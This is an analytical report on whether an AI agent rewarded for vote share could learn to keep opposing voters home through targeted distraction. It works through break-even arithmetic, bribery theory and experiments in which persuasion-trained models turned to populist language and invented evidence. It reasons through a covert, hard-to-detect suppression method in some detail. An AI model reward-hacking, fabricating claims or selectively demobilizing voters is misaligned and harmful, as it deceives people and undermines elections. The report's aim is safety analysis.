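# Demobilization by distraction: could an AI agent rewarded for vote share learn to keep opponents from voting?

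## What a vote-share reward counts, and what distraction means

Demobilization by distraction is a strategy that an AI system working on an election might, in principle, learn. Suppose a campaign lets the system choose much of what a few million people see on their phones, and scores it only on the candidate's share of the vote. The system can raise that share by changing minds or by getting the candidate's supporters to the polls. The share also rises if some of the opponent's supporters spend election day absorbed in a new series or a football tournament and don't vote. These people miss the vote because they are busy, not because anyone lied to them or told them that voting is a waste of time. The question is whether a system trained only on the result would discover this strategy by itself.

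No study known as of December 2026 shows an AI agent learning to keep opponents from voting by distracting them. The idea is a threat model, a reasoned account of how a harm could come about, and it draws on separate literatures: AI research on how training goes wrong, experiments on voters, histories of television and the internet, and records of campaigns that tried to lower turnout. Where AI has already figured in voter suppression, people had the idea, but if an agent arrived at the plan through training, there would be no human planner to catch. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) recounts how someone used generative AI to fake a phone message from President Joe Biden discouraging people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that coordinated groups of AI agents could be used for micro-targeted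 voter suppression, again carrying out a person's plan.

### A town of 100 voters

In a hypothetical town with 100 eligible voters, 30 vote for Adams, 30 vote for Baker and 40 stay home. Turnout, the proportion of eligible people who vote, is 60%. Vote share is a candidate's votes divided by all votes cast. It leaves out the 40 people who stayed home, so Adams has 50%.

Now give Adams a persuasion agent: an AI system that chooses messages or content to influence people, and that its owners train or select on the results. Persuasion proper means changing which candidate a voter prefers. If the agent converts five Baker voters, the count becomes 35 to 25 and turnout stays where it was. Mobilization means getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have abstained; five of those make it 35 to 30, and turnout rises to 65%. Demobilization means causing someone to abstain who would otherwise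 have voted, by any means at all. If five Baker voters stay home, the count is 30 to 25, turnout drops to 55%, and Adams has 54.5% of the vote without having gained a single supporter. (Person for person the three moves are not worth the same, and they do not cost the same either.)

A reward for vote share encourages demobilization because it counts only the people who vote. If the campaign had scored its agent on Adams's votes as a proportion of all eligible people, the score would have stayed at 30 in 100 despite the five missing Baker voters. A reward for winning, or for the margin in votes, also encourages demobilization.

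Something similar happens on online platforms. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes an example with two groups of users. Users who receive no recommendations leave, newcomers tend to resemble those who remain, and the active population drifts towards the group that the system serves. Because the groups start out equal in size, the skew comes from the system's own dynamics. Any average over active users then partly reflects who has left.

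### Four ways to keep people from voting

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, define voter suppression as a strategy that demobilizes, discourages or prevents particular parts of the population from voting. Distraction fits that definition, but it is not one of the four kinds of advertisement they looked for in the 2016 US campaign: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate aimed at people on that candidate's own side. For a question about turnout, it helps to sort the methods instead by their effect on the potential voter.

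False information about voting gets the date, the place or the rules wrong. The Brennan Center's *Digital Disinformation and Vote Suppression* (2020) describes flyers in Franklin County, Ohio, in 2004 that told Republicans to vote on Tuesday and Democrats to vote on Wednesday. Intimidation makes voting look dangerous, as did messages in 2018 about guns at polling places and police rounding people up there. Discouragement means arguing that voting is pointless, that the parties are all the same, or that your community should sit this one out. Kim's research team found plenty of these messages on social media during the 2018 midterms, some under hashtags such as #dontvote, and described them in Truthout's *Voter Suppression Has Gone Digital* (2018).

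Distraction, the fourth method, is demobilization through content or activity that takes up a person's attention without arguing against voting. Because time and attention are limited, it may displace political news (this is usually called attention crowding) or fill the half hour the person would have spent on a trip to the polling station.

The borders are not clean. On election day in 2010, the campaign manager of a candidate for governor of Maryland had robocalls sent to African American households, announcing that the other candidate had already won. That was false, but it gave no wrong date or place; it worked by implying that his supporters could relax, which puts it somewhere between false information and discouragement. Third-party promotion falls outside the scheme for another reason. If five Baker voters in the little town switch to a third candidate, they still vote, Adams still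 has 30 votes out of 60, and an agent that trains on vote share gains nothing from the trouble. (An agent with a reward for winning would gain.)

### Why distraction is the hardest to see

A reader can find a false date, a threat or a call to boycott in the message itself. Yaël Eisenstat, who headed elections integrity work on the advertising side of Facebook in 2018, wrote in Brookings' *How to combat online voter suppression* that false information about dates, locations and procedures is relatively easy to combat with machine learning and human review. She was more worried about less clear-cut messages, the endless talk of fraud and rigged elections that may put people off voting without misstating any procedure. Even those messages are about elections, whereas a distraction such as a clip of last night's goals is not.

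Platforms' rules mostly depend on whether a claim is false. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reproduces moderation instructions based on Google's published policy. They forbid misleading voters about the time, place, means or eligibility requirements of voting, making false claims that could materially discourage voting, and encouraging people to interfere with democratic processes. The goals break none of these rules, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a rule that forbids them.

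Fact-checkers would do no better, judging by their record on easier material. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers had covered all ten election misinformation narratives about improbable results, but only six of the thirty-two about suppression. Suppression stories are often vague and hard to confirm, and distraction gives fact-checkers no story to confirm at all.

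Each item, then, may be true, harmless and exactly what the person wanted to watch, so any harm lies in the pattern of who received what, and when. An agent that shows clips of goals to the whole town is entertaining people. If it shows them only to Baker's voters while the polls are open, because doing so has raised its score before, it is doing more than that, but nobody can tell by looking at the clip or asking one viewer. In a media brief on their study, Kim and colleagues use the term "asymmetric demobilization" because only certain types of voters received the discouraging messages in disproportionate numbers. The advertisements they studied were also suppressive on their face. When the content is harmless, the asymmetry may be the only trace of demobilization.

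*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Somebody watching the goals can know everything else about the video and still not know why they were shown it, so they cannot consent to the influence and have no particular reason to resist it.

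### How training can reach a strategy that nobody named

An outcome-only reward is a training signal that scores the result and ignores how the system achieved it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the standard example, in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent instead drove in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race. In a competition built on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents also stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the game's goal. The paper notes that the agents did not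 know this was undesirable.

They also draw the lesson that the environment matters as well as the scoring rule. Nobody could have predicted the circling from the rule alone, because it depended on the lagoon and on targets that reappear. For an agent rewarded for vote share, the corresponding feature of the environment is that people can stay home instead of voting.

In the election case, the same process might start with the agent varying what it sends to different people, more or less at random. Some Baker voters happen to get more entertainment and less politics than others in the days before the vote. If slightly fewer of these voters turn out, those choices score slightly higher, and training makes them slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the agent would send Baker's voters entertainment as the election approaches, without anything inside the system having to correspond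 to the thought "keep them home".

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that an optimizer need not represent a flaw in its scoring to exploit it, because keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate behaviour on the flaw. This can happen without retraining a model, as when a system generates several candidate outputs and uses whichever scores best, or when someone keeps rewriting its standing instructions and retains the versions that do well. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved a system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. A campaign that only tests variants of its output and keeps the winners applies the same kind of pressure.

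The worry therefore does not depend on the agent having intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, which involves no claim about minds. A capable language model could perhaps arrive at the distraction strategy by such reasoning, since the arithmetic of the little town is not difficult. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender whose owners measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing its user base until the people who remain are easy to predict. The owners care which method it uses, but they specified only the goal.

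### Three conditions

An agent could have an incentive to distract opponents from voting and still not learn to do it, because it has too little data or capacity, or because training settles on another strategy that is good enough. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to perform it given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does perform it. For demobilization by distraction, there can be evidence for or against each of these three conditions.

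An agent can learn to distract opposing voters only if the content it picks holds their attention, keeps some of them from voting, and so raises its score. If entertainment does not lower turnout, or lowers it equally among Adams's and Baker's supporters in an even race, the agent gains nothing from distraction. Because the agent's time and budget are limited, distraction also has to compare well with persuasion and mobilization.

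The agent can act on this incentive only if it has some way to distract people. A system that only drafts campaign speeches has few ways to do that, whereas one that ranks a feed, runs entertainment accounts or works as somebody's daily assistant has many. The agent also needs some way to tell Baker's voters from Adams's. Picking out a subgroup does not seem to be the hard part. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of simulated users while behaving normally with the rest.

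Finally, the training signal has to reveal the effect on turnout. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the choices of simulated voters, but each voter had to pick one of two messages and could not abstain, so keeping people home could never have raised the score. A poll that asks everyone which candidate they prefer would also hide the effect, while one that counts only likely voters would reveal it. Timing is another obstacle, because a real election gives one result after months of work, and a system that learns only from immediate reactions gets no data on how its choices affected turnout.

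That protection can disappear even if nobody changes the reward. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the right prediction for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. Under ordinary training, learners did not exploit this loophole. They began to, sometimes at high rates, when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. A consultancy would be adding the same kind of selection if it ran dozens of agents in local races and replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest after each election.

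Simulated electorates remove the wait between elections, and some already let simulated citizens abstain. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each citizen ends the run with a one for voting or a zero for abstaining. The experiment uses these results to compare messages that urge people to vote, and it doesn't train any agent on vote share.

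## When keeping opponents home beats changing their minds

Whether distraction is more effective than persuasion depends partly on arithmetic that follows from the definition of vote share alone. It also depends on how often a message works and how much it costs, which experiments have to measure.

### The value of one vote

Suppose a candidate has A of the T votes cast, a share of s = A/T. Converting an opponent adds one vote to A and leaves T unchanged, so the share rises by exactly 1/T. Mobilizing a supporter adds one to both A and T, so the share rises by (1 − s)/(T + 1), or about (1 − s)/T when T is large. If an opponent stays home, A does not change and T falls by one, so the share rises by s/(T − 1), or about s/T.

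Converting a Baker voter has the same effect as removing one Baker voter and adding one Adams voter, so the values of mobilization and demobilization add up to the value of a conversion, 1/T. In an even race those two values are equal, so one conversion is worth two opponents kept home. In the little town, five conversions would take Adams to 58.3%, compared with 54.5% if five Baker voters stay home.

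Unless the race is even, mobilization and demobilization have different effects on vote share. For a candidate at 70%, one fewer opposing voter is worth 0.7/T and one more supporter only 0.3/T, where T is the total number of votes cast. A vote-share reward thus pushes a front-runner towards demobilization and an underdog towards mobilization, although the front-runner needs the help least. A campaign that trained its agent in safe seats would reward demobilization most strongly.

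All of this assumes that everybody who stays home is an opponent. Some will not be, and leakage, L, is the fraction of the people kept from voting who would have supported the agent's own candidate. Each lost supporter costs (1 − s)/T, so the average value of a person kept home is

(1 − L)s/T − L(1 − s)/T = (s − L)/T.

If a distraction, such as a football final, keeps every candidate's supporters home at the same rate, L equals s and Adams gains nothing. But the agent does not need to know how any individual votes, because it can target any group where Adams does worse than his average. If he has half the vote in town but a fifth in one neighbourhood, distracting the whole neighbourhood gives a leakage of 0.2, provided that the people who drop out are typical of the voters there.

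### The break-even rule

Suppose that one contact (a clip, say, or an evening's worth of recommendations) has a chance d of keeping home someone who would otherwise have voted, and costs c_d. A persuasive contact has a chance p of converting an opponent who votes, and costs c_p. T cancels, and distraction buys more vote share for the money if

d(s − L)/c_d > p/c_p.

In an even race with a leakage of 0.2, suppose persuasion converts one person per hundred contacts. If both kinds of contact cost the same, d has to exceed 0.01/0.3, or about 3.3%, for distraction to beat persuasion. If distraction costs a tenth as much, the threshold falls to about 0.33%. The 1% persuasion rate is only a round figure, and real rates have to come from randomized experiments.

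| Vote share s | Leakage L | d needed at equal cost | d needed at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10% | 1% |

Poor aim is expensive. As leakage approaches the candidate's own share, the required d grows without limit, and no entertainment is that good.

These chances also count recipients who would not have voted anyway. At 60% turnout, that is four in ten, so a d of 3.3% means keeping home about 5.6% of the people who would have voted. That would be a large effect for a clip of last night's goals, so the case for distraction rests mainly on its low cost. A clip costs about the same to make whether a hundred people or a million watch it, and people watch it willingly.

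An agent that already runs somebody's feed, though, is limited by the number of places in the feed rather than by money. A clip takes up one place, as does an argument, so the threshold goes back up to 3.3%. Distraction regains some of its advantage if people stay longer for the clips, which opens up more places, or if they put the phone down when they see too many arguments.

Mobilization competes for the same budget. If a contact brings out a supporter with chance m and costs c_m, distraction has to beat m(1 − s)/c_m. In the even race with a leakage of 0.2 and equal costs, d must exceed about 1.7m. If reminders bring out more than two supporters per hundred contacts, mobilization is harder for distraction to beat than persuasion that succeeds 1% of the time.

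### Other rewards, other incentives

A campaign could reward its agent for something other than vote share, and that choice affects which voters the agent benefits from distracting. With two candidates, the values are as follows.

| Reward | Conversion | Supporter mobilized | Opponent kept home | Person kept home, with leakage L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share (in units of 1/T) | 1 | 1 − s | s | s − L |
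| Margin in votes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2L |
| Own votes, counted | 1 | 1 | 0 | −L |
| Stated preference of all eligible people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a reward for the margin in votes, a person kept home is worth something whenever leakage is below one half. A trailing candidate meets that condition without any targeting. Suppose that Adams is losing by 4,000 votes to 6,000 and a tenth of all voters stay home, regardless of party. The count becomes 3,600 to 5,400. His share is still 40%, but the deficit has shrunk from 2,000 votes to 1,800, and an agent that trains on the margin has improved its score by making the whole town less likely to vote. For a candidate who is behind, this makes the margin a riskier reward than vote share, since the agent never has to tell Baker's voters from Adams's. (Scoring the margin as a percentage of the votes cast removes the problem. With two candidates, that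 percentage is just 2s − 1.)

Hinich and Ordeshook (1970), in *Plurality Maximization vs Vote Maximization*, complained that theories of party competition often confused candidates who want as many votes as possible with candidates who want as large a lead as possible. The two goals can call for different platforms when people can abstain. In one of their examples, citizens vote only if a candidate stands within a fixed distance of their own views. A candidate who moves towards the centre takes some voters from the rival but loses people at the far edge, who stay home. Each voter taken from the rival adds two to the candidate's lead, so the move helps a candidate who wants a larger lead. A candidate who wants only votes may do better to stay put if there are enough people at the edge.

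A reward for winning does not fit in the table, because a vote then matters only to the extent that it might decide the result. Near a tie, converting an opponent again helps about twice as much as keeping one home. In a safe or hopeless race, neither helps much, so an agent working across many districts would concentrate on the close ones.

Theorems about when these goals coincide cover very little of the distraction problem. In *Plurality and Probability of Victory*, Patty (1999) proved that candidates seeking vote share, margin or the highest probability of winning would all choose the same platform in reply to a rival's, if there are two candidates, all voters look identical to them, and nobody can abstain. Distraction violates the no-abstention condition by definition, and targeting violates the identical-voters condition. In *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters* (1999),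 Patty showed that a balanced contest, in which each voter is equally likely to pick any of the candidates, is a stable outcome (at least against small changes) whether candidates pursue vote share or victory. In lopsided contests the two goals almost never agree, because a candidate seeking vote share values the same increase in any voter's chance of support equally, whereas a candidate seeking to win values it more from voters who are more likely to decide the result.

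An agent whose goal is to win could also benefit from luck. If voters decided independently, a candidate with 48% expected support would be four standard deviations short of a tie among 10,000 voters, but only two short among 2,500. An agent working for that candidate could then improve the odds of winning by reducing turnout equally on both sides. But real voters tend to shift together, which makes a two-point swing about as likely in a small electorate as in a large one, so this is a weak reason to expect indiscriminate distraction.

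The two rewards in the table that give no credit when an opposing voter stays home don't quite match what a campaign wants. For example, an agent trained on stated preference could score very well by winning over people who never vote.

### Why people vote, and where distraction comes in

How large d can be depends on why people vote in the first place. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, started from the axiom that each citizen votes for the party he believes will provide him with the most benefits. But one vote almost never decides an election, so on this account it is hard to see why anybody goes to the trouble. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, therefore added a term for citizen duty. In their calculus, a person votes if

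PB + D > C,

where P is the chance that this one vote decides the result, B is what the person gains if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting, which is mostly time. (The capitals have nothing to do with the campaign's p, d and c.) If P is one in a million and B is worth $10,000, then PB comes to one cent, and duty has to cover nearly all of the cost.

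Critics have found this too convenient. In a 2006 retrospective, one of the two recalled that their first aim had been to show that people react sensibly to how competitive an election is. The same retrospective conceded that the D term raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. For this report, the makeup of D matters less than the fact that many people vote for reasons that do not depend on the result, and that some of them only just manage to vote.

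Distraction can keep people from voting by raising C, which includes the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. A half-hour trip to the polling station therefore has a higher C during a penalty shoot-out than on a dull evening. This can only affect people whose reasons for voting barely outweigh C. Suppose each would-be voter's surplus, PB + D − C, is measured in minutes of spare time. If one in a hundred has a surplus of less than a minute, another one in a hundred has between one and two minutes, and so on, then raising the value of an evening at home by three minutes keeps three in a hundred from voting. Where people can vote by post or over several weeks, they can choose a duller moment, so this effect should mostly disappear.

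The other route is lost information, which works over weeks instead of hours. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes Downs's argument that a rational citizen will not use all the free political information available, because absorbing it takes time. Attention crowding leaves people even less time for this, so they may not learn that the race is close, what the candidates disagree about, or, in the extreme case, that there is an election.

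Knowing less can itself also be a reason to abstain. Theorists call this the swing voter's curse. Someone who knows little, and who trusts that others want the same thing and know more, may prefer to leave the decision to them, because an ill-informed vote could cancel out a better one. In the model of McMurray (2009), the least informed citizens abstain even though voting takes no time or effort, while a substantial fraction of the electorate still votes no matter how many experts there are. But voters in that model share an objective. A committed Baker supporter who has missed a month of news still knows which side he is on and has no reason to leave the decision to others. Lost information should therefore reduce turnout most among people without firm loyalties, and an agent can be least sure that these people would vote for Baker.

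### Voters who choose what to notice

People also choose how much attention to give politics. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) models an election in which each voter receives noisy signals of the candidates' policies and chooses how precise those signals are. Attention ranges from 0, where the voter learns nothing, to 1, where the voter knows the policy exactly. An attention level of a has a cost of −λ log(1 − a), where λ is the unit cost of information, so the cost rises steeply as a approaches 1. Matějka and Tabellini interpret this cost as net of entertainment value, which helps to explain why trivia spreads so easily. They cite surveys from the Bush–Clinton campaign in which 85% of respondents knew that President Bush had a dog called Millie and 15% knew that both candidates supported the death penalty.

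Better entertainment elsewhere effectively raises λ, because an hour of news takes the place of an hour of something more enjoyable. Suppose each further step towards certainty is worth the same amount k to the voter. The voter then chooses attention a = 1 − λ/k. If k is 10, a rise in λ from 2 to 4 cuts attention from 0.8 to 0.6.

Nobody in this model abstains, so it gives no value for d, but it suggests which voters would be hard to distract. In the model, voters with the most at stake pay the most attention, and these tend to be people with extreme views and members of small groups. Matějka and Tabellini also find that Americans with more extreme policy views report in surveys that they follow politics more closely. The most committed Baker voters would therefore be the hardest to distract, and the agent would mainly reach less committed ones, among whom leakage is probably higher.

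A distracted group would also lose influence over policy, even if all its members still voted, because candidates in the model cater to voters who notice what they propose. This loss should be partly self-correcting, since a group that candidates neglect has more at stake and so more reason to pay attention. The agent would also find it hard to distract and persuade the same person, because a Baker voter who has stopped following politics will not notice Adams's arguments either.

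### Paying opponents to stay home

The best-developed theory of demobilization concerns bribes. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) used turnout in New York State from 1870 to 1916 and newspaper election stories of the time to test whether the secret ballot had lowered turnout by reducing rural corruption. According to the summary in *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014), the newspapers showed party workers paying many rural voters to stay home on election day, and the secret ballot shifted party machines (organizations that trade material benefits for political support) from buying votes towards buying abstentions.

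Keeping opponents home can work better than changing their minds because, under a secret ballot, a party worker cannot check how somebody voted but can still see who turns up at the polling station. For the same reason, Nichter (2008) argued in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, rewarding a party's passive supporters for turning up works even if nobody can observe their vote. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models payments for both turnout and abstention. In this model, paying for abstention under an open ballot is possible but never the best use of the money. Under a secret ballot, the best plan is to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay away. More people then act against their own preferences than under the open ballot, and an earlier version of the paper (2009) adds that secrecy may make an election cheaper to buy.

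A persuasion agent is in much the same position as those party workers. Because the ballot is secret, official records in much of the United States show who voted, but not for whom. A campaign that combined these records with its own estimates of whom each person supports could give its agent feedback on each person's turnout, while changes of preference would show up only in polls and local totals. The agent would then learn from an effect on turnout more easily than from an equally valuable effect on opinion.

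Gans-Morse and colleagues give a fuller account of how a political machine should divide its money. They count net votes, the same measure as the margin reward. A switched vote is worth two net votes and a bought abstention is worth one, so the machine will pay up to twice as much for a switch. In their illustration, the machine has $100 and can buy from twelve people, each with their own price. It buys one switched vote for $10, then pays $10 each to a supporter who would have stayed home, an opponent who agrees to stay home, and a non-voting opponent who agrees to vote for the machine. It spends the last $60 on a second switched vote at $40 and a second supporter at $20. Another opponent would have stayed home for $30, but the machine turns this down because $30 is too much for one net vote.

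In their formal model, the machine is at 1 on a political scale and the opposition is at −1. A strong opponent at −0.8 would demand 1.6 to switch sides, or 0.8 per net vote, since a switch changes the margin by two votes. Keeping him home changes it by one, and the price is his surplus from voting, meaning how much he gets out of it. If he only just bothers to vote, with a surplus of 0.1, keeping him home costs an eighth as much per net vote as switching him. If he values voting highly, with a surplus of 1.3, switching him is cheaper per net vote. The strength of his opposition doesn't affect which option is cheaper, because being a firmer opponent adds twice as much to the price of switching him as to the price of keeping him home, and switching him delivers twice as many net votes. The choice depends only on the net cost of voting, which is the trouble of getting to the polls minus any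 fine or disapproval for staying away.

Because voters differ so much, a machine in this model never spends everything on one method. If it buys anyone, it buys some switches, some supporters' turnout, some abstentions, and some non-voting opponents. The break-even rule likewise applies to the next contact. Even if persuasion is better on average, there may be opponents who would never change sides and who nearly didn't vote last time. If an agent can identify them, distraction could be worth using on them alone.

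The comparison with bribery has limits. Gans-Morse and colleagues assume that the machine knows each person's preferences and voting costs through its social networks, and at first that it can enforce the bargain. An agent would have to infer the preferences and costs from data, and its errors would add to leakage. It has no bargain to enforce, but voters haven't promised to stay home, so they can enjoy the clip and still vote. A machine can raise a bribe until the voter accepts, while a distraction can only be as tempting as the best thing on the screen, and Baker's voters already had plenty to watch before the agent arrived. The history of television and the internet can help answer how much difference a little more entertainment would make.

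### What the other side can do

Baker's campaign will respond to the distraction, which the rule so far ignores. If its reminders win back half of the people the agent has distracted, the effective d halves and the threshold in the main example doubles, from 3.3% to 6.7%. Reminding people is also easier than distracting them, because a distraction has to last until the polls close. A reminder has to get through only once, and it can come from a neighbour on the doorstep. Still, reminders cost Baker money that could have gone on persuasion, so Adams may gain even from a distraction that fails.

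Discovery could be worse for the agent. Suppose that news of the tactic angers some of Baker's supporters who had planned to stay home, and that k of them turn out for every person the agent kept away. Each lowers Adams's share by s/T, so the net value of a person kept home falls to (s − L − ks)/T. With s at 0.5 and leakage at 0.2, the gain disappears when k reaches 0.6, or six angry voters for every ten people kept home. But the backlash happens only if people find out, and distraction is hard to detect, which weakens the deterrent considerably. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, k would have to reach 6 to cancel the expected gain.

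A closer race may also work against distraction by raising turnout. Matějka and Tabellini point to work by Coate and Conlin in which a closer election leads more people to vote, but they leave this effect out of their own model. If distraction turned a comfortable Baker lead into a tight race, it might bring out some of the voters it was meant to keep home.

Baker could also get an agent. Gans-Morse and colleagues set aside contests in which rival machines compete for the same citizens, arguing that usually only one party in a community has the networks and resources to deliver rewards. That assumption is reasonable for groceries and cash, but much less so for phones, which both campaigns can reach. If each agent in the town keeps five of the other side's voters at home, the vote is tied at 25 to 25 and turnout falls from 60% to 50%. Neither candidate gains, but if Adams alone switches his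 agent off, he loses by 25 votes to 30.

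## What AI agents learn when trained to persuade

The break-even rule gives the conditions under which distraction would be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to use it during training. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train language models to persuade simulated audiences. These models quickly learn undesirable behaviors, but the experiments have given them almost no opportunity to keep anyone from voting.

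### Two speeches and twenty voters

The experiment most like an election is the one by El and Zou, which came out in October 2025 and is on the 2026 programme of ICML, a large machine learning conference. They started with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model received the biography of a congressional candidate and wrote a one-paragraph campaign speech, with instructions to stay faithful to the biography. It did this more than once for the same candidate. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then read two of the speeches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. (The voters' characters came from a dataset of short biographies. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter, washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.)

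The researchers used two training methods. The simpler one, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model only on the speeches that most voters preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before each one. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the voters had thought. After training on 1,024 candidates, the models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new ones.

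| Model | Training | Result against the untrained version (50% is a tie) | Speeches with populist language | Speeches with added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama | None | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

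GPT-4o checked every speech to produce the last two columns. It counted charged phrases such as "take back" as populist. El and Zou call the last column disinformation, but the check only looked for numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the prompt, so it would miss a lie without a number and flag a true statistic that wasn't in the prompt.

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models and training methods. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback. The increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric are from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points of vote share. These increases are also relative, so 22.3% more disinformation means about 13 more speeches with disinformation in every thousand.

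El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education level, income and type of home area. The vote gains were larger, between 4.0 and 7.1 points, and populist language again rose for both models under both methods. Disinformation did not rise on average, and with one combination of model and method it fell by 12%. The increase in populist language is therefore the more robust finding. One candidate began as a "defender of our Constitution" and, after training, opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

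Human participants judged the sales pitches from a parallel experiment but not the campaign speeches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so some of what a model learns from simulated customers carries over to people.

### Why demobilization could not appear

The simulated voters were instructed to read both statements carefully and choose the candidate they would vote for. They could not abstain, and no other content competed for their attention. Like the stated-preference reward in the previous section, the score gives no credit when an opposing voter stays home.

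The experiment also had no real opponent. During training, both speeches came from the same candidate's biography, so the electorate had no Baker voters to distract. A speech that digressed into last night's game would have lost to one that didn't. Demobilization could not have appeared in these results, however capable the model was, so its absence is no evidence that an agent with more freedom would leave turnout alone. The experiment does support the more general worry, because models explicitly told to stay faithful to a biography still drifted from it when voters rewarded the drift.

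### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, turned 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game in which invented claims are easier to catch. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds, it tries to convince a second model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The juror reports a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability from start to finish, regardless of how the prosecutor achieves it, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

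The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Against a stubborn juror who starts at 10%, a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9. Over 100 training steps, the average gains of the two main models, with four and eight billion parameters, rose from 0.49 and 0.37 to 0.86, while fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, a trained model told the juror about surveillance video from a public house, though the collection has no trials after 1913.

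The model that played the juror also audited the games for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers count 31 of these as acceptable, including logical appeals and storytelling, and 11 as misaligned, including threats, false information and dictating what the juror should believe. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter. To find out which strategies worked, Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, dictating beliefs and false information were among the strategies most closely associated with a large change in the juror's belief. Logical appeals and anchoring, which means setting an early reference point, also went with larger changes. These are correlations, but they suggest that the reward favoured some honest methods as well as dishonest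 ones.

The models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications. When the researchers showed successive versions of a model the same fabricated claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, later versions accepted more of the claims as true. Some of the fabrication is therefore probably error that training amplified, rather than deliberate deception. An extra training exercise made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

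### Which strategies training finds first

Wei and colleagues suggest that optimization can favour whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to discover, which may explain why fabrication grew so much even though honest argument could also earn reward. Fabrication was very easy to discover because the untrained models already did it about once per game, giving training plenty of examples to reinforce, and the reward came at the end of the same short conversation. The juror's instructions also stated that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true. Like the lagoon in the boat race, this rule made one shortcut unusually rewarding. Fabrication would have earned less reward if the juror had been able to check the record.

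Distraction is not among the 42 strategies. The nearest is discouragement, defined as lowering people's confidence in order to influence them. Distraction would also have earned no reward, because a juror who is thinking about something else stays at 10% and the prosecutor gains nothing. A model that writes courtroom arguments is also unlikely to produce entertainment, and training cannot reinforce behavior that the model never produces.

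The size of a training run gives some idea of how rare a tactic can be before it is unlikely to appear in training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader on 1,800 scenarios, with four attempts at each, and went through the set twice, for a total of about 14,400 conversations. A tactic that the untrained model used once in 100,000 conversations would probably never come up in a run of that size.

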